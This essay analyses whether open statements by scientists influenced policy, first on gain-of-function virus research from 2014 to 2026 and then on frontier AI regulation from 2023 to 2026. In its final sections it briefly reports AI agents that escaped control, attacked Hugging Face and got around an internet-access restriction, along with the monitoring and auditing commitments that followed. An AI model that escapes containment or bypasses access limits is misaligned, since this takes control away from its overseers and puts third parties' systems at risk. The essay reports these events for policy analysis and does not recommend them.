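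Anthropic replied three days later in a post by Dario Amodei. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they widen access. But he doubted that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that it helps defenders more than attackers. Developers can hardly monitor how people use released weights, and they cannot withdraw them. His main example was biology, where he feared that a capable model might help somebody produce a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He proposed mandatory testing of both open and closed models before release, with exemptions for the weaker ones that start-ups and universities build.

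The open-weights signers had themselves conceded the point about recall, so Anthropic's commercial interest in closed models does not weaken it. PPC Land reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also warned that users can remove the safeguards from open-weights models and share copies that no one can monitor.

Testing before release would also be more compatible with the argument for openness than a ban, since most models would presumably pass. But a test may miss a danger that outsiders discover only after they have the weights, when the developer can no longer restrict access as it could with a closed model.

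### Companies, model weights and the law

Academic freedom developed mainly to protect scholars from governments, churches and their own universities. It fits companies less well because their researchers usually work on what their employer chooses, and the employer can forbid them to publish. When a company releases a model, it is making a business decision, even if scientists benefit.

The open-weights signers did not claim a right to scientific freedom, and their letter does not oblige them to release anything. OpenAI and Google could sign it and keep their best models closed. A student who needs an open model goes without one whether a law prohibits its release or the company decides to sell access instead, even though only the law restricts the company's freedom. Universities that want reliable access would therefore need more than a promise that governments will not interfere.

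Whether model weights count as speech is a separate question. Jeffrey Quesnelle, founder of the AI company Nous Research, compared SB 1047 with the US government's treatment of encryption as a "munition" in the 1990s. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a case from that dispute, a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges added that what the code can do is still relevant when a court considers the government's reasons for regulating it, which means the government can still regulate some software that counts as speech.

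Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is, and the law on them seems unsettled. Programmers write source code that other programmers can read, whereas training produces billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument. Researchers learn from studying those numbers, which supports treating their release as a kind of publication. But most people who download a model want to use it, which they can do without understanding how it works. A paper describing a model is a much clearer example of speech than the model itself.

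Fouchier's manuscript was closer to ordinary publication than a release of model weights is. A reader would have needed expertise, equipment and time to turn his paper into a virus, whereas someone with enough computing power can run a downloaded model at once. In this respect, releasing weights is more like sending out samples of a virus than printing a description of one. Unlike most viruses in high-containment laboratories, most models are harmless. The comparison shows only that a strong right to publish findings does not automatically extend to distributing what the research produced.

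### Funding conditions and bans

In the 2014 debate, Fouchier distinguished refusing to fund research from prohibiting it. He wrote that funding bodies can decide not to pay for particular work, but that scientists may still do it, publish it, or look for money elsewhere. A funding condition carries no threat of prison, and on Fouchier's account it limits freedom much less than a ban.

The practical difference is smaller for experiments that need expensive high-containment laboratories, because few private donors will pay for them. Scientists have a stronger grievance when they are told to stop an experiment already under way than when a new proposal is refused, because stopping can waste animals, samples and years of a student's work. Duprex complained that the US government had told researchers on SARS and MERS to stop certain ongoing experiments.

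A funding condition comes closest to a ban when it restricts work the government doesn't pay for. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013), a case about health charities, the US Supreme Court held that the government may choose which activities to support but may not use its money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. The case concerned speech, and a court might give experiments less protection. Even so, refusing to fund a dangerous experiment is different from cancelling all of a university's grants because one of its scientists did the experiment with private money.

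Governments have less of this power over AI, but they would gain more by providing the computing and shared training resources that the open-weights signers asked for. A government could require recipients to test their models before releasing the weights. Developers could decline the offer, so it would leave them freer than a law would. The condition would mainly bind universities and small companies, while the companies able to train the most dangerous models could pay for their own computers and ignore it.

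## Whether the 2014 statements changed pathogen research policy

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped funding some of the disputed virus experiments, three months after the Cambridge Working Group had asked for limits on such work. The timing alone does not show that the group influenced the decision, because officials had other reasons to act that summer.

Three tests help separate influence from coincidence. The first is whether the policy came after the statement, which shows little by itself. The second is whether the policy includes what the signatories requested, especially anything nobody else was requesting. The third, and most important, is whether other causes would have produced the policy anyway. This can't be observed directly, so the best substitute is to look at what the government did under similar pressure before the statement.

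### The funding pause of October 2014

The NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014) record officials explaining the pause five days after announcing it. A board member asked why it covered only influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Andrew Hebbeler, of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, answered that the recent laboratory incidents had led officials to focus on the pathogens with the highest pandemic potential that might spread through the air. Funding agencies could make exceptions because the government did not want to weaken preparations for seasonal flu.

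The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) reports that the NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, identifying work it thought the pause covered. Francis Collins, then NIH director, said in December 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

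The policy came 95 days after the Cambridge statement, so it passes the first test, and it also does well on the second. Nicole Lurie, a senior health official, told the NSABB that the government would commission private firms to do a partly quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. She asked the board to consider other methods that might yield similar insights with less risk. The Cambridge signers had asked for a quantitative assessment that included safer approaches, and for the experiments to wait until it was done. The government likewise stopped the work first, then commissioned an assessment and left the decision for later.

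The government's funding pause only partly matched what the Cambridge signers wanted. It withheld money but did not ban any research, and it covered three kinds of virus, whereas the signers were concerned about every potential pandemic pathogen. Scientists for Science had wanted a meeting under a neutral body, and the government arranged for the National Academy of Sciences to hold conferences. But the group had also argued against limiting types of experiment, which the pause did.

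### Accidents, earlier lobbying and the third test

The Congressional Research Service attributes the pause to the debate over the H5N1 studies and to "contemporaneous but unrelated" laboratory incidents. It mentions neither statement, though the debate could include both. Samuel Stanley, the NSABB's chair, came closer to crediting the critics when he told the board that the summer's incidents had "prompted calls for an assessment" of laboratories working with dangerous pathogens, especially those doing gain-of-function studies. The Cambridge statement was the best-known such call.

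The incidents would have led to some response without any statement. Hebbeler told the NSABB that the NIH and the CDC had investigated the causes, that a panel of federal experts was reviewing safety across the government, and that a White House council was examining the rules for regulated pathogens. These are ordinary reactions to a lapse in handling, and none of them required the government to single out gain-of-function research. In July, the Cambridge signers had connected that research with the accidents.

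The Cambridge Working Group was not the first to criticise gain-of-function research. In December 2013, 56 scientists asked the European Commission for a risk-benefit analysis, and in May 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani published their ethical case against the experiments. US officials had known the main arguments since 2012, so they cannot have learned much from the group's statement.

The government had faced those arguments before without cutting off money for a whole class of work. During the outcry of 2012 it left the researchers to halt their own experiments, and in 2013 the health department chose to review proposals one at a time. The pause was therefore a clear change of approach. Two things had changed by October 2014. The accidents had happened, and there was an organised public demand to stop the experiments first and assess them afterwards. These developments came within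 weeks of each other, so their dates cannot show which had more effect.

Most likely, the accidents made officials willing to act and the statement helped determine what they did. This is an inference from how closely the pause resembled what the statement requested. A White House memo showing that officials had planned the pause before 14 July would overturn it.

### The review, from 2014 to 2017

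Both camps addressed the NSABB at its October meeting. Paul Duprex, of Scientists for Science, said that gain-of-function work had shown how flu viruses spread, helped with vaccine production and kept health officials better informed. He added that the feared catastrophe had not happened. He also objected to the term "gain-of-function" because it could describe much of basic virology, including the work that led to the measles vaccine.

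Lipsitch presented an early version of his risk calculation and suggested an unusual way to judge the benefits. He wanted the government to compare two hypothetical research programmes. One would include gain-of-function studies alongside work on surveillance, universal flu vaccines and other alternatives, while the other would drop those studies and spend the money saved on more of the alternatives. The value of the disputed studies would be whatever the first programme could achieve beyond the second. Almost any competent study produces some new knowledge, so this test is stricter than asking whether a study would teach us anything.

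The critics got a review of the research, but the NIH had already dropped several of them from the board that conducted it.

Officials expected final recommendations in August 2015, but the NSABB did not report until May 2016. The National Academies held public meetings in December 2014 and March 2016, and Gryphon Scientific carried out the commissioned assessment. The NSABB found that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried risks serious enough to need further oversight. These were studies likely to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It recommended an extra review of such proposals before funding. It did not recommend a ban, though it accepted that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks.

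The White House science office turned this advice into guidance for federal agencies in January 2017. That December, the Department of Health and Human Services published a framework for reviewing proposals to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, and the NIH lifted the pause after 38 months. A panel of officials would examine each proposal and advise the agency that wanted to fund it.

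The table shows how far the two groups' requests had been met by the end of 2017. "Met" means that what a group requested had happened, whether or not its statement caused it.

| Group and request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge: curtail the experiments until an assessment is complete | Partly met | The pause lasted until after the assessment, but covered three kinds of virus, allowed exemptions and applied only to federal money |
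| Cambridge: a quantitative, objective and credible assessment | Partly met | Gryphon put numbers on accidents but not on the benefits |
| Cambridge: use safer approaches whenever possible | Partly met | Reviewers had to consider alternatives, but only ones that answered the same scientific question |
| Cambridge: a process like Asilomar | Partly met | Scientists debated in public, but officials wrote the rules |
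| Scientists for Science: a meeting under a neutral body | Met | The National Academies held two |
| Scientists for Science: no limits on types of experiment | Unmet, then largely met | The pause imposed such limits, and the 2017 framework removed them |
| Scientists for Science: rely on existing reviewers and safety committees | Partly met | Case-by-case review continued, with a new federal layer on top |

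In *The Fauci factor*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised the experiments, complains that the Gryphon report came only after the controversy had erupted and that nobody ever weighed the risks against the supposed benefits. The first complaint is fair, because the researchers had made the viruses years before the report. The second goes too far, because Gryphon did assess the benefits, though not in numbers that anyone could compare with the risks.

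The Cambridge signers had more success during the pause than after it. In 2018 the department's panel approved new influenza work at the laboratories of Yoshihiro Kawaoka and Ron Fouchier, whose experiments had started the dispute, and the government did not publish the panel's reasoning. The signers had obtained an assessment, but it did not lead to the result Lipsitch had predicted. Scientists for Science had lost the argument about the pause, but the permanent rules were closer to its position because they did not rule out any type of experiment in advance.

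The framework also had a narrow reach. The Congressional Research Service found that only the health department had set up a review process in response to the 2017 guidance. The framework did not cover private laboratories, and the same briefing cites an estimate, also by Gryphon, that they do a quarter of US research on human pathogens.

### COVID-19 and the policy of 2024

The pandemic gave politicians a much stronger reason to care about these gaps. The EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, had used NIH money to study bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the city where the first known cases appeared. Some critics argued that the study should have been halted under the 2014 pause and reviewed under the 2017 framework. Others disagreed, saying the altered viruses were no more transmissible because the original could already infect human cells. The NIH reportedly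 concluded that neither policy applied.

The disagreement exposed a weakness in a rule that covered only experiments officials expected to make a virus more dangerous. For the Wuhan study, the agency funding the work made that prediction. Both 2014 groups had argued about how strict the review should be but had hardly discussed how to decide which research would be reviewed.

Nobody has established that the pandemic came from a laboratory. The Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded in December 2024 that the virus had probably escaped through a research-related accident, while the Democratic minority thought both a natural and a laboratory origin remained plausible. The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad* notes that the National Intelligence Council considered a natural origin more likely, but with low confidence.

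In May 2024 the Biden administration published a new policy, due to take effect a year later. The NIH told its grant recipients that the policy merged and replaced the 2017 rules and two older policies on research that could be misused. The new policy brought more research under review and gave universities more responsibility for identifying it, but kept the 2017 principle that reviewers should judge proposals individually.

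### The executive order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, just as the Biden policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that halted funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The Congressional Research Service wrote in July that it was unclear which rules applied in the meantime.

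Two days after the order, the NIH said in its *Implementation Update* that it would accept no new applications for such research and intended to suspend existing grants. In a further notice in June, which the University of Maine quoted to its researchers, the NIH said it would terminate projects run by foreign organisations in "countries of concern" or in places without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest until a new policy was ready. According to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*, grant holders had 13 days to report any work that met the definition.

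The order repeated the 2014 sequence of a suspension followed by permanent rules, but this time the suspension was not pending a risk assessment. The replacement policy was due in early September 2025 and appeared more than ten months late.

### The ban of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026 and announced on 28 July, forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by two conditions. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, or recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as overwhelmed hospitals or heavy losses to farming.

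A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that might lead to one of these outcomes. A government can fund it only after an independent body has checked that it is not in the banned category. The researcher and the university must first assess its risks and benefits and explain how they will change the experiment to keep it within the rules. Researchers who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

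Some of this comes closer to the Cambridge position than any earlier US policy did. The applicant has the burden of proof, and research that isn't approved gets no funding. The reviewers must have no conflicts of interest, their names must be available, and they must report on their recommendations each year. Lipsitch and Galvani had wanted disinterested judges, and the 2017 panel, which did not publish its reasoning, had fallen well short of that.

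The ban differs from the Cambridge statement in other respects. The policy provides for a review at least every four years, but not for an assessment that would end the restrictions. It states that in "clear cases" the benefits do not outweigh the risks, whereas the signers had asked for an assessment of the risks and benefits. It also covers any biological agent, including those that harm only crops or livestock. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of research societies, describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to rules based on the possible consequences of the research.

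The policy also covers some privately funded work, though less strictly. Universities that take federal money for the life sciences must report any such experiments they conduct with other funds. Companies that take no such money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledges that stopping all of this research would require new legislation.

Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to tell universities how the policy would work. Another passage gives them 180 days to issue their own guidance, which would run into January 2027. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still had the policy under future changes and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. The list was reasonably up to date, since it included other NIH notices from that month. The NIH therefore seems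 to have missed the November deadline, though other agencies may have published guidance.

The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant recipients, says that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous must stay paused until the agency sets its requirements. Some of them may restart once the guidance and the review body exist. Until then, the delay holds up projects that the reviewers would have approved as well as those that the policy forbids.

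### Reactions to the ban

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected to the policy the day after it was announced. ASM (2026) argued that the policy defines several kinds of research so broadly that shutting them down would make it harder to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks. It called the difference between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous, and noted that the penalties for a mistake are high.

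The wording supports this complaint. Research is banned if it has a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome but may go to reviewers if it "could potentially" have one, and the policy does not define the boundary between the two. A footnote adds that possible contributions to medicines and vaccines should be weighed against the possible harm. The ban might therefore cover one experiment but not an equally risky one that is much more useful. That may be sensible, but a virologist filling in the form has to guess how much usefulness is enough, with five years of funding at stake.

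Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research". Scientists for Science had made nearly the same argument 12 years earlier. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the policy would confuse researchers about what the government would fund.

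In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomed a ban on experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka, and approved of making the lead researcher responsible for spotting trouble. ASM found the review of uncertain cases the most confusing part of the policy, but Wain-Hobson liked it because no list could anticipate everything biologists might do. His reservations were that the policy did not name the countries of concern and that the grey areas still needed discussion.

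How much science the ban will stop depends on how officials apply it. A 2026 review by Godbold and colleagues found only 15 papers that met the federal criteria. If the banned class is that small, the policy should disrupt little research, and ASM's fear of a ban on "swaths of research" would be exaggerated. But a count of published papers leaves out experiments that researchers abandoned or never proposed. It also cannot show how cautiously universities will interpret an unclear definition, and their caution would probably account for most of the lost work.

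### What the later policies owe to 2014

The 2026 ban passes the first test of influence because it came after the Cambridge statement, but a gap of 12 years makes that very weak evidence. On the second test, the ban targets the same research as the Cambridge signers did but adopts little of the procedure they proposed. Wain-Hobson traced most of its seven listed outcomes to an older source, the Fink Report, a study of research that could be misused, published by the US National Academies in 2004. The Cambridge statement proposed nothing like the ban's restrictions on foreign laboratories.

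COVID-19 did far more than the 2014 statements to bring about those restrictions. Jay Bhattacharya, who became director of the NIH in April 2025, supports the theory that the virus leaked from the Wuhan institute. He said that year that he wanted to put foreign collaborations on a sounder footing "so that a Wuhan situation never happens again", according to The Economist's report on cuts to overseas grants. He was not discussing the ban on domestic experiments, so the remark is only indirect evidence of why the government adopted it.

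Electoral politics explains another part of the change. The Biden administration tightened the case-by-case review and the Trump administration replaced it with a prohibition, although both had heard the same scientific arguments and lived through the same pandemic. The 2014 arguments and the pandemic therefore cannot explain the difference by themselves. In the NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya presented the policy as fulfilling a pledge from his confirmation hearing. The Republican senator Rand Paul had made ending this funding a priority and had repeatedly introduced bills on the subject.

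Demand for stricter rules predated the election, however. The 2026 policy relies partly on a provision in the 2023 appropriations act, which Congress passed under Joe Biden. The Biden policy had already begun to tighten the rules, and some further tightening was likely whoever won in 2024. The change of president is probably why that tightening took the form of a ban.

The 2014 arguments still had some influence on later policy. After COVID-19, the government cut off foreign laboratories and also turned against flu experiments in American universities. The move against flu experiments makes more sense as a continuation of the older dispute, during which politicians had come to see such work as a distinct and suspect kind of research. Much of that shift happened in 2011 and 2012, before either group existed. The more specific legacy of 2014 is the funding pause, which showed that a president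 could halt a whole class of experiments without new legislation. Trump used the same power in 2025, but he did not promise the impartial assessment that the Cambridge signers had made the condition for lifting the restrictions.

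## Whether the open letters changed AI policy

No leading AI developer stopped training because of the pause letter. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he did not present this as a concession to the letter, which he thought lacked technical nuance. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4.

The letter's main request was therefore not met by the deadline it set. It is harder to judge whether this letter and the later ones influenced governments, mainly because, as with the 2014 statements, it is hard to know whether governments would have acted anyway.

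### The pause letter's other requests

The organisers claimed some success. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) lists developments since March: the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress had held hearings on large-scale risks, and the White House had called emergency meetings. Stuart Russell, who signed the letter, thought governments had finally "returned to the office" and read the warning. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another signer, was less impressed. "No new laws have passed," he wrote, and no major company had committed to disclosing its training data.

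Both could be right, since a letter can get officials' attention without leading to a law. But ChatGPT came out four months before the letter, and GPT-4 eight days before. Either release would probably have led to hearings on its own. The European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021, and by December 2022 the member states wanted it to cover general-purpose systems.

In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act responded to the pause letter with an open letter of their own. They found parts of the pause letter alarmist but agreed with its central message, and they asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to convene a global summit on AI. This is stronger evidence of influence than timing alone, because they named the pause letter as their reason for writing. It does not show that the letter changed the act,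 which they were already negotiating.

The polls the institute cited are weaker evidence. Most Americans polled distrusted AI companies to regulate themselves, but a poll taken after the letter cannot show what people thought before it. To measure the letter's effect on public opinion, researchers would need comparable surveys from before and after 22 March 2023, and they would still have to separate its effect from that of GPT-4's release.

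The drafters had also asked for several things besides a pause. The table compares those requests with policy by December 2026.

| Request in the pause letter | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of powerful systems | Illinois passed a law requiring safety audits; six companies promised in 2026 to hire external auditors | Partly met |
| A capable regulator dedicated to AI | The EU created an AI Office; Britain created an institute that tests models but cannot forbid them; the US has no such regulator | Partly met |
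| Tracking of powerful systems and large stores of computing power | A US reporting rule of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Met, then withdrawn |
| Liability for harm caused by AI | California's governor vetoed the best-known attempt; a US task force is considering how existing law applies | Mostly unmet |
| Public money for safety research | Britain funded its institute | Partly met |

Governments adopted more of the letter's ideas than the failed pause suggests, but most of those ideas were common in AI policy before 2023. The EU's 2021 proposal, for example, already required checks on high-risk systems. The letter may have helped get these ideas adopted, but governments could have found them elsewhere.

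By September 2023 the Future of Life Institute was demanding more than it had before. It wanted developers to register large amounts of computing power and to obtain a licence for each powerful system by proving it safe. Governments adopted something like the registration but not the licence. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, complained that nobody had the means to halt development if it became dangerous: "The steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". The employees who signed Pacing the Frontier made nearly the same complaint three years later, so governments had apparently made little progress on this by then.

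### The extinction statement and the summit at Bletchley

The extinction statement had a more visible effect on what leaders said. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it on 26 October in the speech announcing a British AI safety institute, though he added that people need not lose sleep over the risk yet.

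A leader may quote a statement because it is useful, without having been persuaded by it. In Britain, much of the policy came before the extinction statement, which appeared on 30 May 2023. The government announced £100 million for a task force on advanced AI models on 24 April. On 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all of whom signed the statement, and the official account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". On 7 June, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

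The summit announcement came eight days after the statement, but Sunak had already heard the warning privately from some of its most important signers. The European parliamentarians had been asking for a summit since April. The statement probably made it easier for a prime minister to discuss extinction in public without sounding eccentric, but little suggests that he would have cancelled his plans without it.

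At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Like the extinction statement, the declaration treated the danger as grave but did not specify a remedy. It committed nobody to slow down or to get permission for a new model. The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, is the most durable result. It tests frontier models, often before their release, but has no power to block a release.

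President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order cites neither letter. Biden's officials had already negotiated voluntary safety commitments with AI companies in July and September, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The order extended that work, and the letters were at most one of several pressures behind it.

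President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised the previous summer. The order had been in force for less than 15 months. A president can issue or revoke an executive order quickly because it needs no vote in Congress, and the signers of an open letter have little influence over who wins an election.

Lawmakers continued to use the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations after the order ended. California included it in both of its main frontier AI bills. A 2026 Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives that July, used it too, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes. Lawmakers thus kept the idea that special rules should apply only to the largest models. The pause letter had expressed this idea less precisely, with the phrase "more powerful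 than GPT-4".

### Rival letters and California's two bills

California's SB 1047 is the clearest case of opposing letters sent to one person about one decision. Academics wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom both for and against the bill. Companies and members of Congress also wrote to him, as did more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, who supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

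Newsom did not fully agree with either group of academics in his veto message. He objected mainly to the bill covering models according to their size and cost. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and because the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. Some opponents made a similar argument, that governments should regulate uses of AI instead of the models themselves. Like the academics who called the bill's benefits "hypothetical", Newsom also wanted rules based on empirical evidence.

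But Newsom accepted the supporters' most important premise. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that there should be safety protocols with clear and enforceable consequences. The academics who asked for a veto had complained mainly about the bill's effect on open-source models, which he did not mention in his message. His stated reasons for the veto were mostly different from theirs.

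A year later to the day, Newsom signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The table compares the two.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties falling on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent severe harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
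| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year | No requirement |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Penalties | The state could sue a developer whose failure of care caused severe harm | Up to $1 million for each violation |

Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 in 2024 was that it regulated by size, but he later signed SB 53, which does the same. The two bills differ in what they require of developers. SB 53 mainly requires a company to disclose its precautions and follow them, whereas under SB 1047 a company would have had to take adequate precautions and could have been taken to court for failing to do so.

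The path from SB 1047 to SB 53 also suggests that the opponents had some influence. On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that several experts would advise him on new rules, including Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who had criticised the bill. In June 2025 the group she helped to lead recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and SB 53 includes all three. As an adviser, Li probably did more to shape the law than the hundreds of people who signed letters, though Newsom may have chosen her partly because of her public opposition.

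The supporters of SB 1047 had argued that California should act before a disaster, and a year later it did, by passing a law weaker than that bill. Nobody can tell how much their letter contributed, since Wiener would have tried again without it.

### The year after the superintelligence statement

The first US policies to follow the superintelligence statement of October 2025 went in the opposite direction. On 11 December, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In February 2026 his officials called a Utah AI bill "unfixable", although a Republican had written it and it would have required little more of the largest developers than public safety plans and incident reports. The bill died in the state senate. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group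 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In official American usage the term now covers ordinary chatbots, so a request to prohibit superintelligence sounds like a request to prohibit all AI. This is awkward for campaigners, whose request depends on distinguishing superintelligence from existing AI. Trump said he simply disliked the old name, and there is no evidence that he chose the new one with the statement in mind.

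The idea of a ban won some support in Congress. In November 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* listed bans on superintelligence and compulsory "kill switches" among the proposals attracting support from both parties. That month Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, she was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. The latest warning from inside a company therefore prompted her more directly than a statement from the year before.

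The midterm elections of 3 November improved the prospects of such bills. Democrats won both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, but the question combined the two issues. Voters also approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, but people often oppose data centres because of electricity bills and water use, so these votes may not reflect concern about superintelligence.

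### Pacing the Frontier and the July incidents

The effect of Pacing the Frontier is unusually hard to isolate because events were moving quickly when it appeared on 28 July 2026. OpenAI had just disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and the US government had already become more willing to intervene before that.

Trump signed an order in June setting up a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before their release. Crowell & Moring thought this was a reaction to the models' hacking abilities. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* adds that a 60-day deadline under the order expired on 1 August, so officials were busy with frontier AI in the week the statement came out. The government had also made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan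 reported.

The best way to separate the statement's influence from that of the incidents is to ask what each would have led a government to do. An attack by escaped agents is a reason to require better containment, monitoring and incident reporting. The employees instead wanted tools that would let governments slow automated AI research across many companies and countries, which might include ways to verify what a rival is training. If policy had begun to provide such tools, the statement would be a plausible cause.

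| Measure | Started before 28 July? | Deals with agents escaping control? | Provides tools for pacing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination of models before release | Yes, in June | Partly, through concern about hacking | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, on 23 July | Partly, through incident reporting | No |
| Company pauses | No | Yes | No |
| White House accord | No | Yes | No, though the companies will meet to set standards |
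| US-China channel for AI incidents | Yes, in talks since May | Yes | No |

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved in the attack. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In late September it stopped most remaining training and testing of its most capable models after another agent got around a restriction on internet access. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

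These were the first substantial pauses by frontier developers since the pause letter, but the incidents are enough to explain them. OpenAI said it would resume when it had better safeguards. Its own policy also required it to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level of danger before the company had adequate controls, and several outside experts told Fortune that the attack might have met that threshold. The employees' statement had not asked any company to stop.

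The pauses also qualify an argument in the statement. Its signers wrote that competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone, yet OpenAI did so twice in two months. A company can evidently stop for a few weeks to repair its safeguards. The pauses do not show whether it could hold back for a year while its rivals continued, which was the situation the signers had in mind.

The statement's clearest effects were on other people's proposals. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published a week later in response, set out ideas for domestic regulation. It defined pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed in a given place. In September, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the subject. Dario Amodei, who had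 signed the statement, titled his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The employees had given the debate a vocabulary and a specific idea to argue about, even if the government had not acted on it.

Amodei went further than the statement by arguing for an actual slowdown. TechRadar's feature on the reaction, also titled Pacing the Frontier, links the sudden agreement among chief executives to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that everyone might die. Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to keep America's lead over China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters. China's foreign ministry accused the companies of fearmongering.

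### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to hire an external auditor, and to give an independent board committee oversight of both. The accord suggests it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

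The commitments are easier to trace to the incidents than to the employees' statement. The signatories promised controls to prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, which is roughly what had gone wrong in July. The pause letter had called for external auditors in 2023, and Amodei had promised two weeks before the accord to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems. Nothing in the accord would slow automated research.

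Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal means of enforcement. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting with officials on 3 December to have the internal team and the external auditor in place by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company would also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then. Outsiders will therefore soon be able to check whether the auditors are in place, which is more than they could check with the extinction statement, but they may not learn what the auditors find.

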